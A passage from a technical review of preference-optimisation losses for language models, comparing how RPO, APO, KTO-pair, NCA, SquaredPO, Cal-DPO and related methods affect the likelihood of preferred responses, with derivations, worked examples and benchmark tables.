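Liu and colleagues tested RPO in 2024 by repeating the training of two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, Zephyr-beta and Zephyr-gemma, with and without the added term. They set η to 0.005, which in their formula makes the term's push only 1% as strong as DPO's at the start of training. Preferred responses still stayed notably more likely than with DPO alone.

The gains in answer quality were modest. GPT-4 rated RPO's answers better than DPO's in 56% of 150 test comparisons for Zephyr-beta and 54% for Zephyr-gemma. With so few comparisons, neither result is clearly different from an even split. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for Zephyr-beta, but only from 15.4% to 15.5% for Zephyr-gemma.

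Pang and colleagues found much larger effects on reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-2-70B-chat after one round of training on school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH).

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Supervised, preferred solutions only | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
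| Supervised training, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with retention term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

The combined loss did best on all three tasks. Doing the supervised training first worked less well than including it in the loss. Supervised training alone raised the likelihood of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, while the combined loss made correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely. Three more rounds brought accuracy on GSM8K to 81.6%.

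These gains may not come from preventing displacement. On ARC-Challenge and MATH, the likelihood of the preferred solutions barely rose under plain DPO, but it did not fall, and the retention term still added more than five points on MATH. Supervised training alone achieved most of that gain, so the term may have helped mainly by teaching the model to write correct solutions.

The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (June 2026) still teaches the combined loss for reasoning and gives this second explanation. It argues that DPO trains a model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones without necessarily teaching it to produce the correct ones. Its example settings for TRL, a widely used training library, give both parts of the loss a weight of 1.

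### A side-by-side comparison

Cho and colleagues compared both designs with DPO in a paper that also introduced their own loss. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback to observe the training dynamics. Preferred responses became less likely under DPO and more likely with either added term. DPO-Positive kept the model close to the reference policy. The retention term pushed the probability of preferred responses towards 100% and that of dispreferred ones towards zero, and the model moved far from the reference. Training for so many passes on so little data encourages memorisation, which makes the contrast sharper than it would be in an ordinary run.

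In a smaller test with four prompts and four possible responses to each, DPO-Positive stopped the preferred response's probability from falling but in one case left it almost unchanged. Some responses outside the data also remained too likely. A retention term avoided both problems.

The differences on benchmarks were small. IFEval measures whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a required format.

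| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with retention term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |

Neither design beat DPO in every column, and each figure comes from a single run, so differences of about a point may be noise. The retention term did not reproduce Pang and colleagues' large gain on GSM8K. The two studies used models of very different sizes, but they also used different kinds of data. Cho and colleagues used pairs from a public dataset rather than the model's own solutions, and Pang and colleagues had written that the term might not be necessary for responses from other sources.

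### Capability loss with the preferred response held in place

Keeping preferred responses likely does not guarantee that a model retains its other abilities. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Ye Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on tasks involving company financial filings, using DPO with a retention term, and averaged both parts of the loss over tokens. β and the retention weight were both 0.5, so from the start the retention term pushed up the likelihood of the preferred response twice as hard as the DPO term did.

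In 447 of the 647 preference pairs, the preferred response was a long analytical answer and the rejected one was a shortened version without its numbers and dates. In the other 200, the preferred response was a correct call to a software tool and the rejected one was the same call with the wrong tool name. Training changed only small matrices added to 8 of the model's 32 layers, equivalent to 0.034% of its parameters.

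Yuan ran the training with eight random seeds and fixed the analysis plan after pilot runs on two of them, so results from the other six could not have influenced the plan. The main analysis was an equivalence test, which is used to check whether a change is small enough to ignore. An ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference simply because there is too little data. Accuracy on a task counted as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lay entirely within 5 points of zero, both across seeds and across test questions, and the change for at least seven of the eight seeds was also within that range.

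| Task (160 questions each) | Before | After | Change in points | Interval across questions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields from a passage | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 | preserved |
| Writing a tool call | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 | not shown to be preserved |
| Choosing one of five labels for a query | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 | not preserved |

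The likelihood of the preferred responses hardly changed. Their average log-ratio per token stayed between −0.07 and +0.05, while that of the dispreferred responses fell to −14.2. Over 96% of the margin therefore came from suppressing dispreferred responses. These figures are for the 4-bit version of the model used in training. With unquantised weights, the final margin was about 3 instead of 7, and the preferred responses' log-ratio fell to −0.17 before recovering to −0.03.

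Label accuracy fell early in training rather than gradually as the margin grew. It had dropped by 8.6 points after 20 steps and reached 58.7% at a margin of about 3, when a fifth of the answers were not valid labels. Many of these were invented labels in the right style. Invalid answers later became less common, but valid but incorrect labels became more common. Final accuracy ranged from 49% to 77% across seeds.

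The study has no run without the retention term, so it does not establish what caused the loss. The strong push against dispreferred responses may have caused it, or the retention term itself may have, since most of the text it rewarded was long analytical prose and the worst-affected task required a single label. The study does show that large capability losses can occur without likelihood displacement on the training pairs. A retention term acts directly only on the responses in its data, and the log probability per token of the correct test answers still fell by 0.15 for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for labels.

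### Whether the preferred response is worth imitating

A retention term trains the model to imitate the preferred response, even when both responses are poor. It also works against delta learning, which relies on the quality gap between the two responses in a pair. A preferred response from a weaker model can provide a useful contrast even if the model being trained already writes better answers, but imitating it would make those answers worse.

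Yuan and colleagues, in their work on gradient entanglement, write that the preferred response should become more likely when a stronger model wrote it, or when it is a human demonstration of how to solve a mathematics or coding problem. They consider it unclear whether this should happen in the original form of RLHF, where both responses come from models that are still in training.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that, even on mathematics, adding the term to repeated rounds of DPO made results worse. The paper argues that the term contributes to a collapse in the variety of the model's outputs, and that it helps mainly when the initial supervised training has left the model substantially underfitted. This could explain part of Pang and colleagues' large gains, since Llama-2-70B-chat had not been fine-tuned on their three tasks and supervised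 training alone improved its results on all of them.

Nor can the term add information that the pairs lack, such as the contrast between refusing and complying in the refusal experiment.

DPO-Positive makes a weaker assumption because its added term does not reward making the preferred response more likely than it is under the reference policy. The term still penalises any fall below that level, even when the model is replacing a mediocre preferred response with a better answer of its own.

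## Anchoring each response's score to the reference policy

Retention terms and DPO-Positive can push the preferred response's likelihood up but never down. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that some datasets require pushing it down, because a preference pair records only which of two answers is better, not whether either is better than what the model already writes. Suppose the preferred responses in a dataset typically rate 8 out of 10 and the dispreferred ones 6. A model whose own answers rate 5 should move towards the preferred responses, but one whose answers rate 9 would get worse by doing so.

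This situation is common. About 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback came from models that rank below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. So whether a response is desirable depends on the model being trained as well as on the response.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed anchored preference optimisation (APO) in 2024 and published a journal version in 2025. APO is a family of controllable objectives, meaning losses that let the trainer specify whether each response's likelihood should rise or fall. They define an anchored objective broadly, as any loss that favours a wider margin and also constrains an individual score. Losses with a retention term are therefore anchored but not controllable.

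### APO-zero and APO-down

The two main variants are

$$L_{\mathrm{zero}} = -\sigma\big(s(y^{+})\big) + \sigma\big(s(y^{-})\big), \qquad L_{\mathrm{down}} = \sigma\big(s(y^{+})\big) - \sigma\big(s(y^{+}) - s(y^{-})\big)$$

APO-zero has a separate term for each response. Its loss falls when the preferred score rises and when the dispreferred score falls, so it suits data whose preferred responses are better than the model's own. APO-down suits data whose preferred responses are worse. Its first term falls when the preferred score falls, and its second falls when the margin between the two scores widens, so the dispreferred score has to fall further than the preferred one.

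The table applies these losses to the two states from the earlier example, with β = 1. The preferred response's probability rose from 0.40 to 0.60 in state A and fell to 0.20 in state B.

| Loss | Reference | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| APO-zero | 0 | −0.400 | −0.256 |
| APO-down | 0 | −0.257 | −0.524 |

The APO-zero loss is lower in state A, and the APO-down loss is lower in state B. With β = 1, σ(s(y)) is the trained model's probability for y divided by the sum of the trained and reference models' probabilities for y. The APO-zero loss in state A is therefore −0.60/(0.60 + 0.40) + 0.10/(0.10 + 0.40) = −0.400.

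The difference is starker in the three-response example from Xu and colleagues, where the two compared responses start with a probability of 0.5 each and an unseen one starts at 0. Unlike DPO, APO-zero has a single minimum in this example, where the preferred response has a probability of 1. For APO-down, once the dispreferred response's probability reaches 0, the loss is −1/(1 + 2p), where p is the preferred response's probability. This loss is lowest when p is also 0 and the unseen response has all the probability.

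APO-down therefore produces likelihood displacement by design. It does not specify which responses should gain probability, so the result is good only if the model's other answers are better than the preferred one. That may hold for a strong chat model trained on weaker models' answers. The assumption is riskier in safety training, because the responses outside the pairs can include compliance with unsafe requests, as they did in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment.

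### Gradients and saturation

The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues write as δ(z). By the chain rule, the gradients of the two losses are

$$\nabla_{\theta} L_{\mathrm{zero}} = -\beta\,\delta\big(s(y^{+})\big)\, g_w + \beta\,\delta\big(s(y^{-})\big)\, g_l$$

$$\nabla_{\theta} L_{\mathrm{down}} = -\beta\,\big[\delta(m) - \delta\big(s(y^{+})\big)\big]\, g_w + \beta\,\delta(m)\, g_l$$

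With g_w and g_l defined as before, each training step again has the form a·g_w − b·g_l. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, point out that this is true of any loss that depends on the model only through the log probabilities of the two responses. Giving each response its own term changes the weights a and b but not the two gradient directions. Whether the preferred response's probability rises still depends on a/b and on how much the gradients overlap.

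The factor δ is largest at a score of 0 and shrinks as the score moves away from 0 in either direction, an effect called saturation.

| Score | δ | Share of the weight at a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 1 or −1 | 0.197 | 79% |
| 2 or −2 | 0.105 | 42% |
| 5 or −5 | 0.0066 | 2.7% |
| 10 or −10 | 0.00005 | 0.02% |

In APO-zero, a/b equals δ(s(y⁺))/δ(s(y⁻)), so the response that has moved less from the reference policy has the larger weight. When displacement begins, the dispreferred response's score usually falls further than the preferred one's, which increases the relative weight on raising the preferred response. If the preferred score is 0 and the dispreferred score is −4, DPO's weight on both gradients is 0.018β, so training on this pair has almost stopped. APO-zero gives the dispreferred response nearly the same weight, but still gives the preferred one a weight of 0.25β.

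Saturation also applies to responses whose scores have moved the wrong way. DPO gives the largest weights to the pairs that the model gets most wrong, but APO-zero gives almost no weight to a preferred response with a very low score. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proved the same property for a related loss. They noted that ignoring such a response protects the model from noise if the response is mislabelled, but leads to underfitting if it is a hard example that the model needs. They suggest a lower β and more passes over the data to reduce the risk of underfitting.

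### When β is small

Close to a score of 0, σ(z) is approximately ½ + z/4. Substituting this into the two losses gives

$$L_{\mathrm{zero}} \approx -\tfrac{1}{4}\,m, \qquad L_{\mathrm{down}} \approx \tfrac{1}{4}\,s(y^{-})$$

Near the reference policy, APO-zero therefore depends only on the margin, as DPO does. With β = 0.1 instead of 1, every score in the example is a tenth as large, and APO-zero's losses in the two states are again almost equal (−0.0447 in state A and −0.0445 in state B). APO-down's loss still differs between them (−0.035 and −0.062), because the dispreferred response is less likely in state B.

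The anchor in APO-zero matters only once log-ratios are comparable to 1/β, which is 10 when β = 0.1. That would be a huge change for a single token, but a 200-token response reaches it if its tokens' log probabilities change by an average of 0.05 each. In the refusal experiment, DPO lowered the preferred responses' log probabilities by an average of 48 to 59. With β = 0.1, this gives scores of about −5 to −6, where the sigmoid in APO-zero's loss is nearly flat.

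In some runs, most log-ratios never grow large enough for the anchoring to take effect. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, replaced the sigmoids in APO-zero with a hinge, which pushes each log-ratio with constant strength until it reaches a cut-off. They set the cut-off to 10 and β to 0.1, and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for three passes over the data. The log-ratios rarely reached the cut-off even late in training, and the hinge loss behaved much like the original APO-zero. Below the cut-off, the two hinge terms add up to a constant minus the margin, so for most pairs this loss did not anchor either response. With β at 1 or above, many pairs passed the cut-off within a few iterations and training stalled.

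A smaller β also lets the dispreferred response's probability fall much further before the response's weight fades. In APO-zero speech experiments reported in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026), reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 increased the average drop in the log probability of the model's original outputs from 0.5 to 9.2 per token.

### What the anchor does not guarantee

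D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say that APO-zero explicitly pushes the likelihood of preferred responses up and that of dispreferred responses down. The two terms in its loss do push in these directions, but both act on the same parameters, so the likelihoods may not both move as intended.

At the start of training, both scores are 0, so APO-zero's weights are a = b = β/4 and DPO's are a = b = β/2. The first APO-zero step is therefore half the DPO step, in the same direction. If DPO begins by lowering the preferred response's score, so will APO-zero. This helps to explain why DPO followed APO-zero in the first steps when D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked scores on 100 held-out pairs from each of four datasets. DPO later came to resemble APO-down. By the end, scores for both responses were highest under APO-zero and lowest under APO-down.

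In the earlier example with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the preferred response becomes more likely only if a is more than twice b. If the preferred score is 0, δ(s(y⁻)) must be below 0.125, so the dispreferred score must be below about −1.76. At that score, with β = 0.1, the dispreferred response would be about 45 million times less likely than under the reference policy.

If the two gradients stayed fixed, the preferred score would fall from 0 to about −0.51 before it began to rise, and by then the dispreferred score would be about −1.85. With β = 0.1, a score of −0.51 means that the preferred response is about 160 times less likely than under the reference policy. Its likelihood then recovers and rises above its reference value, whereas under DPO the likelihoods of both responses keep falling. In a real model the gradients change during training, so recovery is not certain, but the example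 shows that one run can look like DPO early on and quite different later.

*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) used pairs of responses that differed by a single noun phrase or token, and chose APO-zero over DPO because such nearly identical pairs are a known cause of displacement. Suppose the gradients of such a pair are (10, 0) and (11, 1). The preferred response then becomes more likely if a/b exceeds 1.1, which happens once the dispreferred score is below about −0.62. If a/b exceeds about 1.11, the dispreferred response becomes more likely too. APO-zero can therefore reverse the fall in the preferred response's probability sooner for such a pair, but only a narrow range of weights makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely.

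APO-zero does little to raise a preferred response whose likelihood has already fallen far below the reference. In the printer example from Lan and colleagues, DPO lowered the preferred response's log probability by 107. With β = 0.1, that would be a score of −10.7, at which APO-zero's weight is less than 0.01% of its starting value. This could matter in practice if training on other pairs lowers a preferred response's likelihood that far, because training on its own pair would then do little to restore it. DPO-Positive's penalty, by contrast, grows as the preferred score falls.

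Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that under their loss, which likewise treats responses separately, the scores of desirable and undesirable responses both fall if the learning rate is too high. They add that even with good settings, the scores of desirable responses may stay flat if the reference policy has already had supervised fine-tuning and is hard to improve on.

APO-down has a similar gap between its purpose and its first step. At the start, δ(m) and δ(s(y⁺)) are both 0.25, so a = 0 and the loss pushes down only the dispreferred response. On this step, the preferred response's probability falls if the two responses' gradients have a positive inner product, stays the same if the product is zero, and rises if it is negative. As the dispreferred score drops, the margin widens and δ(m) shrinks. With a preferred score of 0 and a margin of 1.39, for example, a is −0.09β and the loss pushes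 the preferred response down directly.

When both scores are negative, this push reverses (a becomes positive) if the preferred score has fallen more than half as far as the dispreferred one. If the gradients are at right angles, each response moves independently, so training tends towards a preferred score of about half the dispreferred score.

The data also limits the trainer's control. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues chose one variant for a whole dataset, but some preferred responses in a dataset can be better than the model's answers and others worse. They suggest scoring each pair with a reward model before training and choosing a variant for each. This would reintroduce a reward model, but only to sort the data.

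### The paired form of KTO

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), the method of Ethayarajh and colleagues, predates APO and uses single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. It takes its name from two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues derived a version for preference pairs, KTO-pair:

$$L_{\mathrm{KTO\text{-}pair}} = -\sigma\big(s(y^{+}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big) - \sigma\big(\beta\,\mathrm{KL} - s(y^{-})\big)$$

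Here KL is the divergence of the trained model from the reference policy, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). It equals the average log-ratio of responses sampled from the trained model, so β KL is their average score. Training pushes the preferred response's score above this average and the dispreferred response's score below it. The average is never negative, so the target for the preferred response is at least its reference likelihood. The dispreferred response can score below the average and still be more likely than it was at the start.

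If the KL term is 0, this loss equals the APO-zero loss minus 1, because σ(−s(y⁻)) = 1 − σ(s(y⁻)). The two losses then have the same gradients. The KL term is 0 at the start of training, for example, because the trained model and the reference policy are identical. KTO-pair can therefore displace the preferred response in the same way as APO-zero and DPO.

The KTO-pair and APO-zero losses diverge as the model moves away from the reference. In the example with β = 1, the KL term is 0.23 in state A and 0.81 in state B, and KTO-pair's loss is −1.378 and −1.146 respectively. The gap between the two states is 0.232, compared with 0.144 under APO-zero, because in state B the anchor has risen while the preferred response's score has fallen. But this also puts the preferred response further from its anchor and closer to saturation. Its weight in state B is 0.149, compared with 0.222 under APO-zero,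 so the pull back towards the reference is weaker.

Calculating the KL term exactly would require sampling from the model throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a small batch with a response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with 0. All examples in the batch share this estimate. It is biased, and it is treated as a constant when computing gradients, so it shifts the anchor but is not directly optimised.

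They write that the term can be fixed at 0 if the reference policy has already had supervised fine-tuning on the desirable responses. In an experiment with Mistral-7B, removing the term lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 49.5% on GSM8K and from 52.6% to 49.0% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared KTO with an unpaired form of APO-zero, which is KTO with the term fixed at 0, and found neither consistently better. KTO took 40% to 54% longer to train because it has to calculate the term.

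### Noise Contrastive Alignment

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, arrived at an anchored loss from a different starting point. Imagine drawing a response with equal chance from the reference policy or from an ideal, fully trained model. The task is to guess which of the two produced it. If the trained model stands in for the ideal one, the estimated probability that the response came from the ideal model is

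$$\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x) + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sigma\Big(\log \frac{\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)$$

This depends on a single response, so training on the task controls each log-ratio and not only the difference between two. For a preference pair, Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) treats the preferred response as a sample from the ideal model and both responses, with half weight each, as samples from the reference. With the log-ratio multiplied by β as in DPO, the loss is

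$$L_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\log\sigma\big(s(y^{+})\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma\big(-s(y^{+})\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma\big(-s(y^{-})\big)$$

The first term raises the preferred response's score, and the other two terms lower the scores of the preferred and dispreferred responses. Differentiating gives the weights a = β[1 − 1.5σ(s(y⁺))] and b = ½βσ(s(y⁻)). With β = 1, the loss is 1.081 in state A and 1.341 in state B, so NCA also assigns the lower loss to the state in which the preferred response gained probability.

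At the start a and b are both β/4, so NCA's first step is identical to APO-zero's. The two differ in how they treat a preferred response that has moved:

- **Below the anchor.** As the preferred score falls, NCA's weight on it grows from β/4 towards β, while APO-zero's fades to nothing. In the example with fixed gradients, the preferred score turns at about −0.18 under NCA, compared with −0.51 under APO-zero.
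- **Above the anchor.** NCA's weight on the preferred response reaches 0 at a score of log 2, or about 0.69, and is negative beyond it. APO-zero keeps pushing the response up, though ever more weakly.

In NCA, the anchor gives the preferred response a target as well as a floor. With β = 1, the target is twice the response's reference probability. With β = 0.1, it is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times that probability. The dispreferred response has no target, so its score can fall without limit, but the gradient pushing it down shrinks as it falls.

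Chen, He and colleagues tracked likelihoods during training on preference pairs and on responses with numerical ratings. In both cases, preferred responses became less likely under DPO or its generalisation to rated responses, and more likely under NCA. They then trained two Mistral models on UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for reasoning tasks, and averaged the results of eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics.

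| Model | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

The larger model had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's preferred responses. DPO then lowered its average by 6.2 points, while NCA raised it by 1.6. The smaller model had no such fine-tuning, so its 11.2-point gain under NCA may come partly from learning to write solutions like the preferred ones, as with the retention term in Pang and colleagues' experiment. Comparing NCA with a retention term, or with supervised fine-tuning of the smaller model on the same responses, could have tested this, but neither comparison is reported.

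NCA had no such advantage on general instructions. With two rated responses per prompt from UltraFeedback, it scored 73.2 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades conversations, and 89.9 on AlpacaEval. The generalised form of DPO scored 73.8 and 90.7. Chen, He and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and coding, where good responses are rare and it helps to stay close to the preferred one. They suggest that DPO may be better for tasks such as summarisation and role-play.

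### Other losses called "anchored"

*Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the name "anchored preference optimization" for a loss quite different from APO's, a term −log σ(s(y⁺)) added to DPO's loss. The term anchors only the preferred response, and there is no variant for lowering that response's score. Unlike APO-zero, it changes the first step. Combined with DPO's loss, it gives weights of a = β and b = β/2, so in the example with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the preferred response would initially hold steady instead of falling. As in NCA, the pull also strengthens when the preferred score drops below 0.

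*ADPO* (Wang, 2025) introduces Anchored Direct Preference Optimization, which calculates the log-ratio of every candidate response to a prompt, converts these into relative probabilities that add up to one, and trains them to match a target distribution. The "anchor" is the reference policy, but the method does not anchor individual scores, because adding the same amount to every log-ratio leaves the loss unchanged. Wang presents this as an advantage because it cancels biases shared by a whole group of responses. For a pair with a definite label, the loss is exactly the DPO loss with β equal to one divided by Wang's temperature setting, and it gives states A and B the same value.

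## Anchoring by changing the divergence or the weights on the two responses

DPO's scores are log-ratios because the RLHF objective uses the KL divergence to measure distance from the reference policy. Changing this measure changes the loss, and some researchers have looked for a measure that keeps preferred responses likely. Others keep the KL divergence but set targets for the scores, limit the change in the pair's combined probability, or give the dispreferred response less weight.

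### Replacing the KL divergence

An f-divergence measures the distance between two policies by applying a function f to the probability ratio t, a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference policy:

$$D_f = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\big(t(y)\big), \qquad t(y) = \frac{\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad f(1) = 0$$

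The KL divergence has f(t) = t log t. When a policy maximises reward minus βD_f, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve it. The quantity r(x,y) − βf′(t) is therefore the same for every response with positive probability, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss

$$L_f = -\log\sigma(M), \qquad M = \beta f'(t_{+}) - \beta f'(t_{-})$$

where t₊ and t₋ are the ratios for the preferred and dispreferred responses. For the KL divergence, f′(t) = log t + 1. The ones cancel and the result is DPO.

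This derivation works only if the best policy gives every response some probability. For smooth f, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* proves this is guaranteed exactly when f′(t) falls to −∞ as t approaches 0. Earlier work had also required f to be convex. The chi-squared divergence, ½(t − 1)², does not meet this condition because its slope at 0 is only −1. Huang and colleagues therefore added t log t to it, which gives chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), with f′(t) = t + log t.

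### The condition for displacement resistance

The loss contains f′ only for the two compared responses, so different objectives can lead to the same loss. One such objective penalises distance from the reference only for responses in the preference data. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derived DPO from this objective and proved that both responses tend to lose probability under the objective's optimal policy.

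The paper on f-divergences extends the result. Suppose f has a single lowest point, at t = c, where c ≤ 1, and some unseen response has a reward at least as high as that of any response in the data. Then every optimal policy gives each response in the data at most c times its reference probability. If a policy gave a response more, moving the excess to the best unseen response would reduce the penalty without reducing the reward.

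For the KL divergence, f(t) = t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, so both responses end with at most 37% of their reference probability. For χPO the limit is 57%. The paper calls f "displacement-resistant" if its lowest point is at t = 1 or above, and the KL divergence does not meet this condition.

However, the lowest point depends on how f is written. Adding k(t − 1) to f, for any nonzero constant k, moves the lowest point but leaves f(1), the divergence and the loss unchanged. The divergence stays the same because the added terms sum to zero over all responses. The loss stays the same because f′ increases by k for both responses, which cancels in the loss. For example, t log t − t + 1 also gives the KL divergence and the DPO loss, but it is lowest at t = 1 and meets the condition.

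The paper requires only f(1) = 0, but to compare losses fairly, their functions also need the same slope at t = 1. The table gives the lowest point of each function in the form given in the paper, and again after adding the linear term that sets this slope to 0 or 1. SquaredPO is the paper's own method.

| Loss | f(t) | As written | Slope 0 | Slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | t log t | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 |
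| χPO | ½(t − 1)² + t log t | 0.57 | 1 | 0.57 |
| SquaredPO | ½(log t)² | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |

All three functions meet the condition with slope 0, and none does with slope 1. The slope matters only in the objective that leaves unseen responses free, where the extra term penalises each unit of probability on the compared responses by βk. Since the loss is the same for every k, the condition reflects the choice of objective more than the loss itself.

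Meeting the condition does not guarantee that the preferred response stays likely. Under the theorem, with c = 1, no response in the data can exceed its reference probability, and the preferred response falls below that if an unseen response has a higher reward. The paper describes the condition as necessary but not shown to be sufficient. The condition also concerns optimal policies, not the path training takes.

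### SquaredPO

The function f(t) = ½(log t)² is not convex, and it gives the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{SquaredPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\frac{\log t_{+}}{t_{+}} - \beta\,\frac{\log t_{-}}{t_{-}}\Big)$$

This objective is DPO with β divided by each response's probability ratio. As the preferred response becomes less likely, its effective β grows, which according to the paper should counteract the drop in probability.

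Every loss in this family gives the update a·g_w − b·g_l, where a = βσ(−M)·t₊f″(t₊) and b = βσ(−M)·t₋f″(t₋). The factor t·f″(t) is 1 for DPO, 1 + t for χPO and (1 − log t)/t for SquaredPO. At the start of training every ratio t is 1, so a = b and the first step is in the same direction as DPO's.

After that, SquaredPO often gives more weight to the dispreferred response, because that response has usually fallen further. In state B of the earlier example, where the preferred response's probability halved and the dispreferred one's fell to a twelfth, a/b is 0.08. With β = 1, SquaredPO's loss is 0.003 in state A, where the preferred response gained probability, and practically zero in state B, so minimising it favours the displaced state. χPO's loss is lower in state A (0.047) than in state B (0.104).

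SquaredPO may limit displacement mainly by ending training on a pair early. Suppose β = 0.01, as in the paper's experiments, and the preferred response is as likely as it is under the reference policy. Once the dispreferred response's log-ratio reaches −6, M is about 24 and the gradient has almost vanished, whereas DPO's margin would be only 0.06.

Another drawback is that the loss lowers the probability of a preferred response once it is more than about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference policy, and further raises the probability of a dispreferred response above the same level. This happens because the ratio (log t)/t peaks at t = e.

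The main experiment trained small adapter matrices in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 92,900 pairs of Reddit summaries. Preferred responses still became less likely with SquaredPO, but by less than with DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Of the preferred responses that had lost probability after one pass over the data, 99.6% lost more in each of the next three passes with DPO, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. For Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% and 1.6%. The displacement measurements did not include χPO, although Huang and colleagues had analysed a setting in which DPO causes displacement and χPO does not.

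The comparison of answer quality included all three losses. The table gives each trained model's win rate against the original Llama model on held-out posts, as judged by GPT-4.

| Passes over the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but none of the models was much better than the one it started from. A model barely changed by training would also score about 50% in this test. After one pass, DPO was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-controlled win rate of 29.6% against 29.2% for SquaredPO and 29.3% for χPO. The experiments used standard DPO settings, which were not tuned for SquaredPO.

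### Cal-DPO and fixed targets for the scores

Cal-DPO, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives each score a target. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe it as DPO without β plus two squared errors:

$$L_{\mathrm{Cal}} = -\log\sigma(m/\beta) + \big(s(y^{+}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2 + \big(s(y^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2$$

The targets would ideally be the true rewards of the two responses, but these are unknown, so Cal-DPO uses ½ for every preferred response and −½ for every dispreferred one. With β = 0.1, the targets are met when the preferred response is about 150 times as likely as under the reference policy and the dispreferred one about 150 times less likely. With β = 1, the loss is 0.95 in state A and 5.52 in state B.

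Differentiating gives the weights

$$a = \sigma(-m/\beta) - 2\beta\big(s(y^{+}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big), \qquad b = \sigma(-m/\beta) + 2\beta\big(s(y^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Both weights start at ½ + β, so Cal-DPO can also begin by lowering the preferred response. But as the scores fall, the loss pushes the preferred response back up more strongly. With β = 0.1 and both scores at −2, a is 1.0 and b is 0.2, so the preferred response has five times the weight. The drawback is that the loss resists pushing a dispreferred response much below its target, however bad the response is. Cal-DPO also assumes that every preferred response deserves the same increase, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' argument about strong models and weaker data gives reason to doubt.

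Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) has a very similar loss, which Asadi and colleagues describe as Cal-DPO without the DPO term. In Cho and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-0.5B, SPPO scored 26.6 on IFEval and DPO scored 25.3.

### C2-DPO and limits on moving probability

C2-DPO, which its authors first called C-3DPO, constrains the two responses together. In its general form, the constraint is

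$$\varphi\big(\pi_{\theta}(y^{+})\big) + \varphi\big(\pi_{\theta}(y^{-})\big) = \varphi\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+})\big) + \varphi\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-})\big)$$

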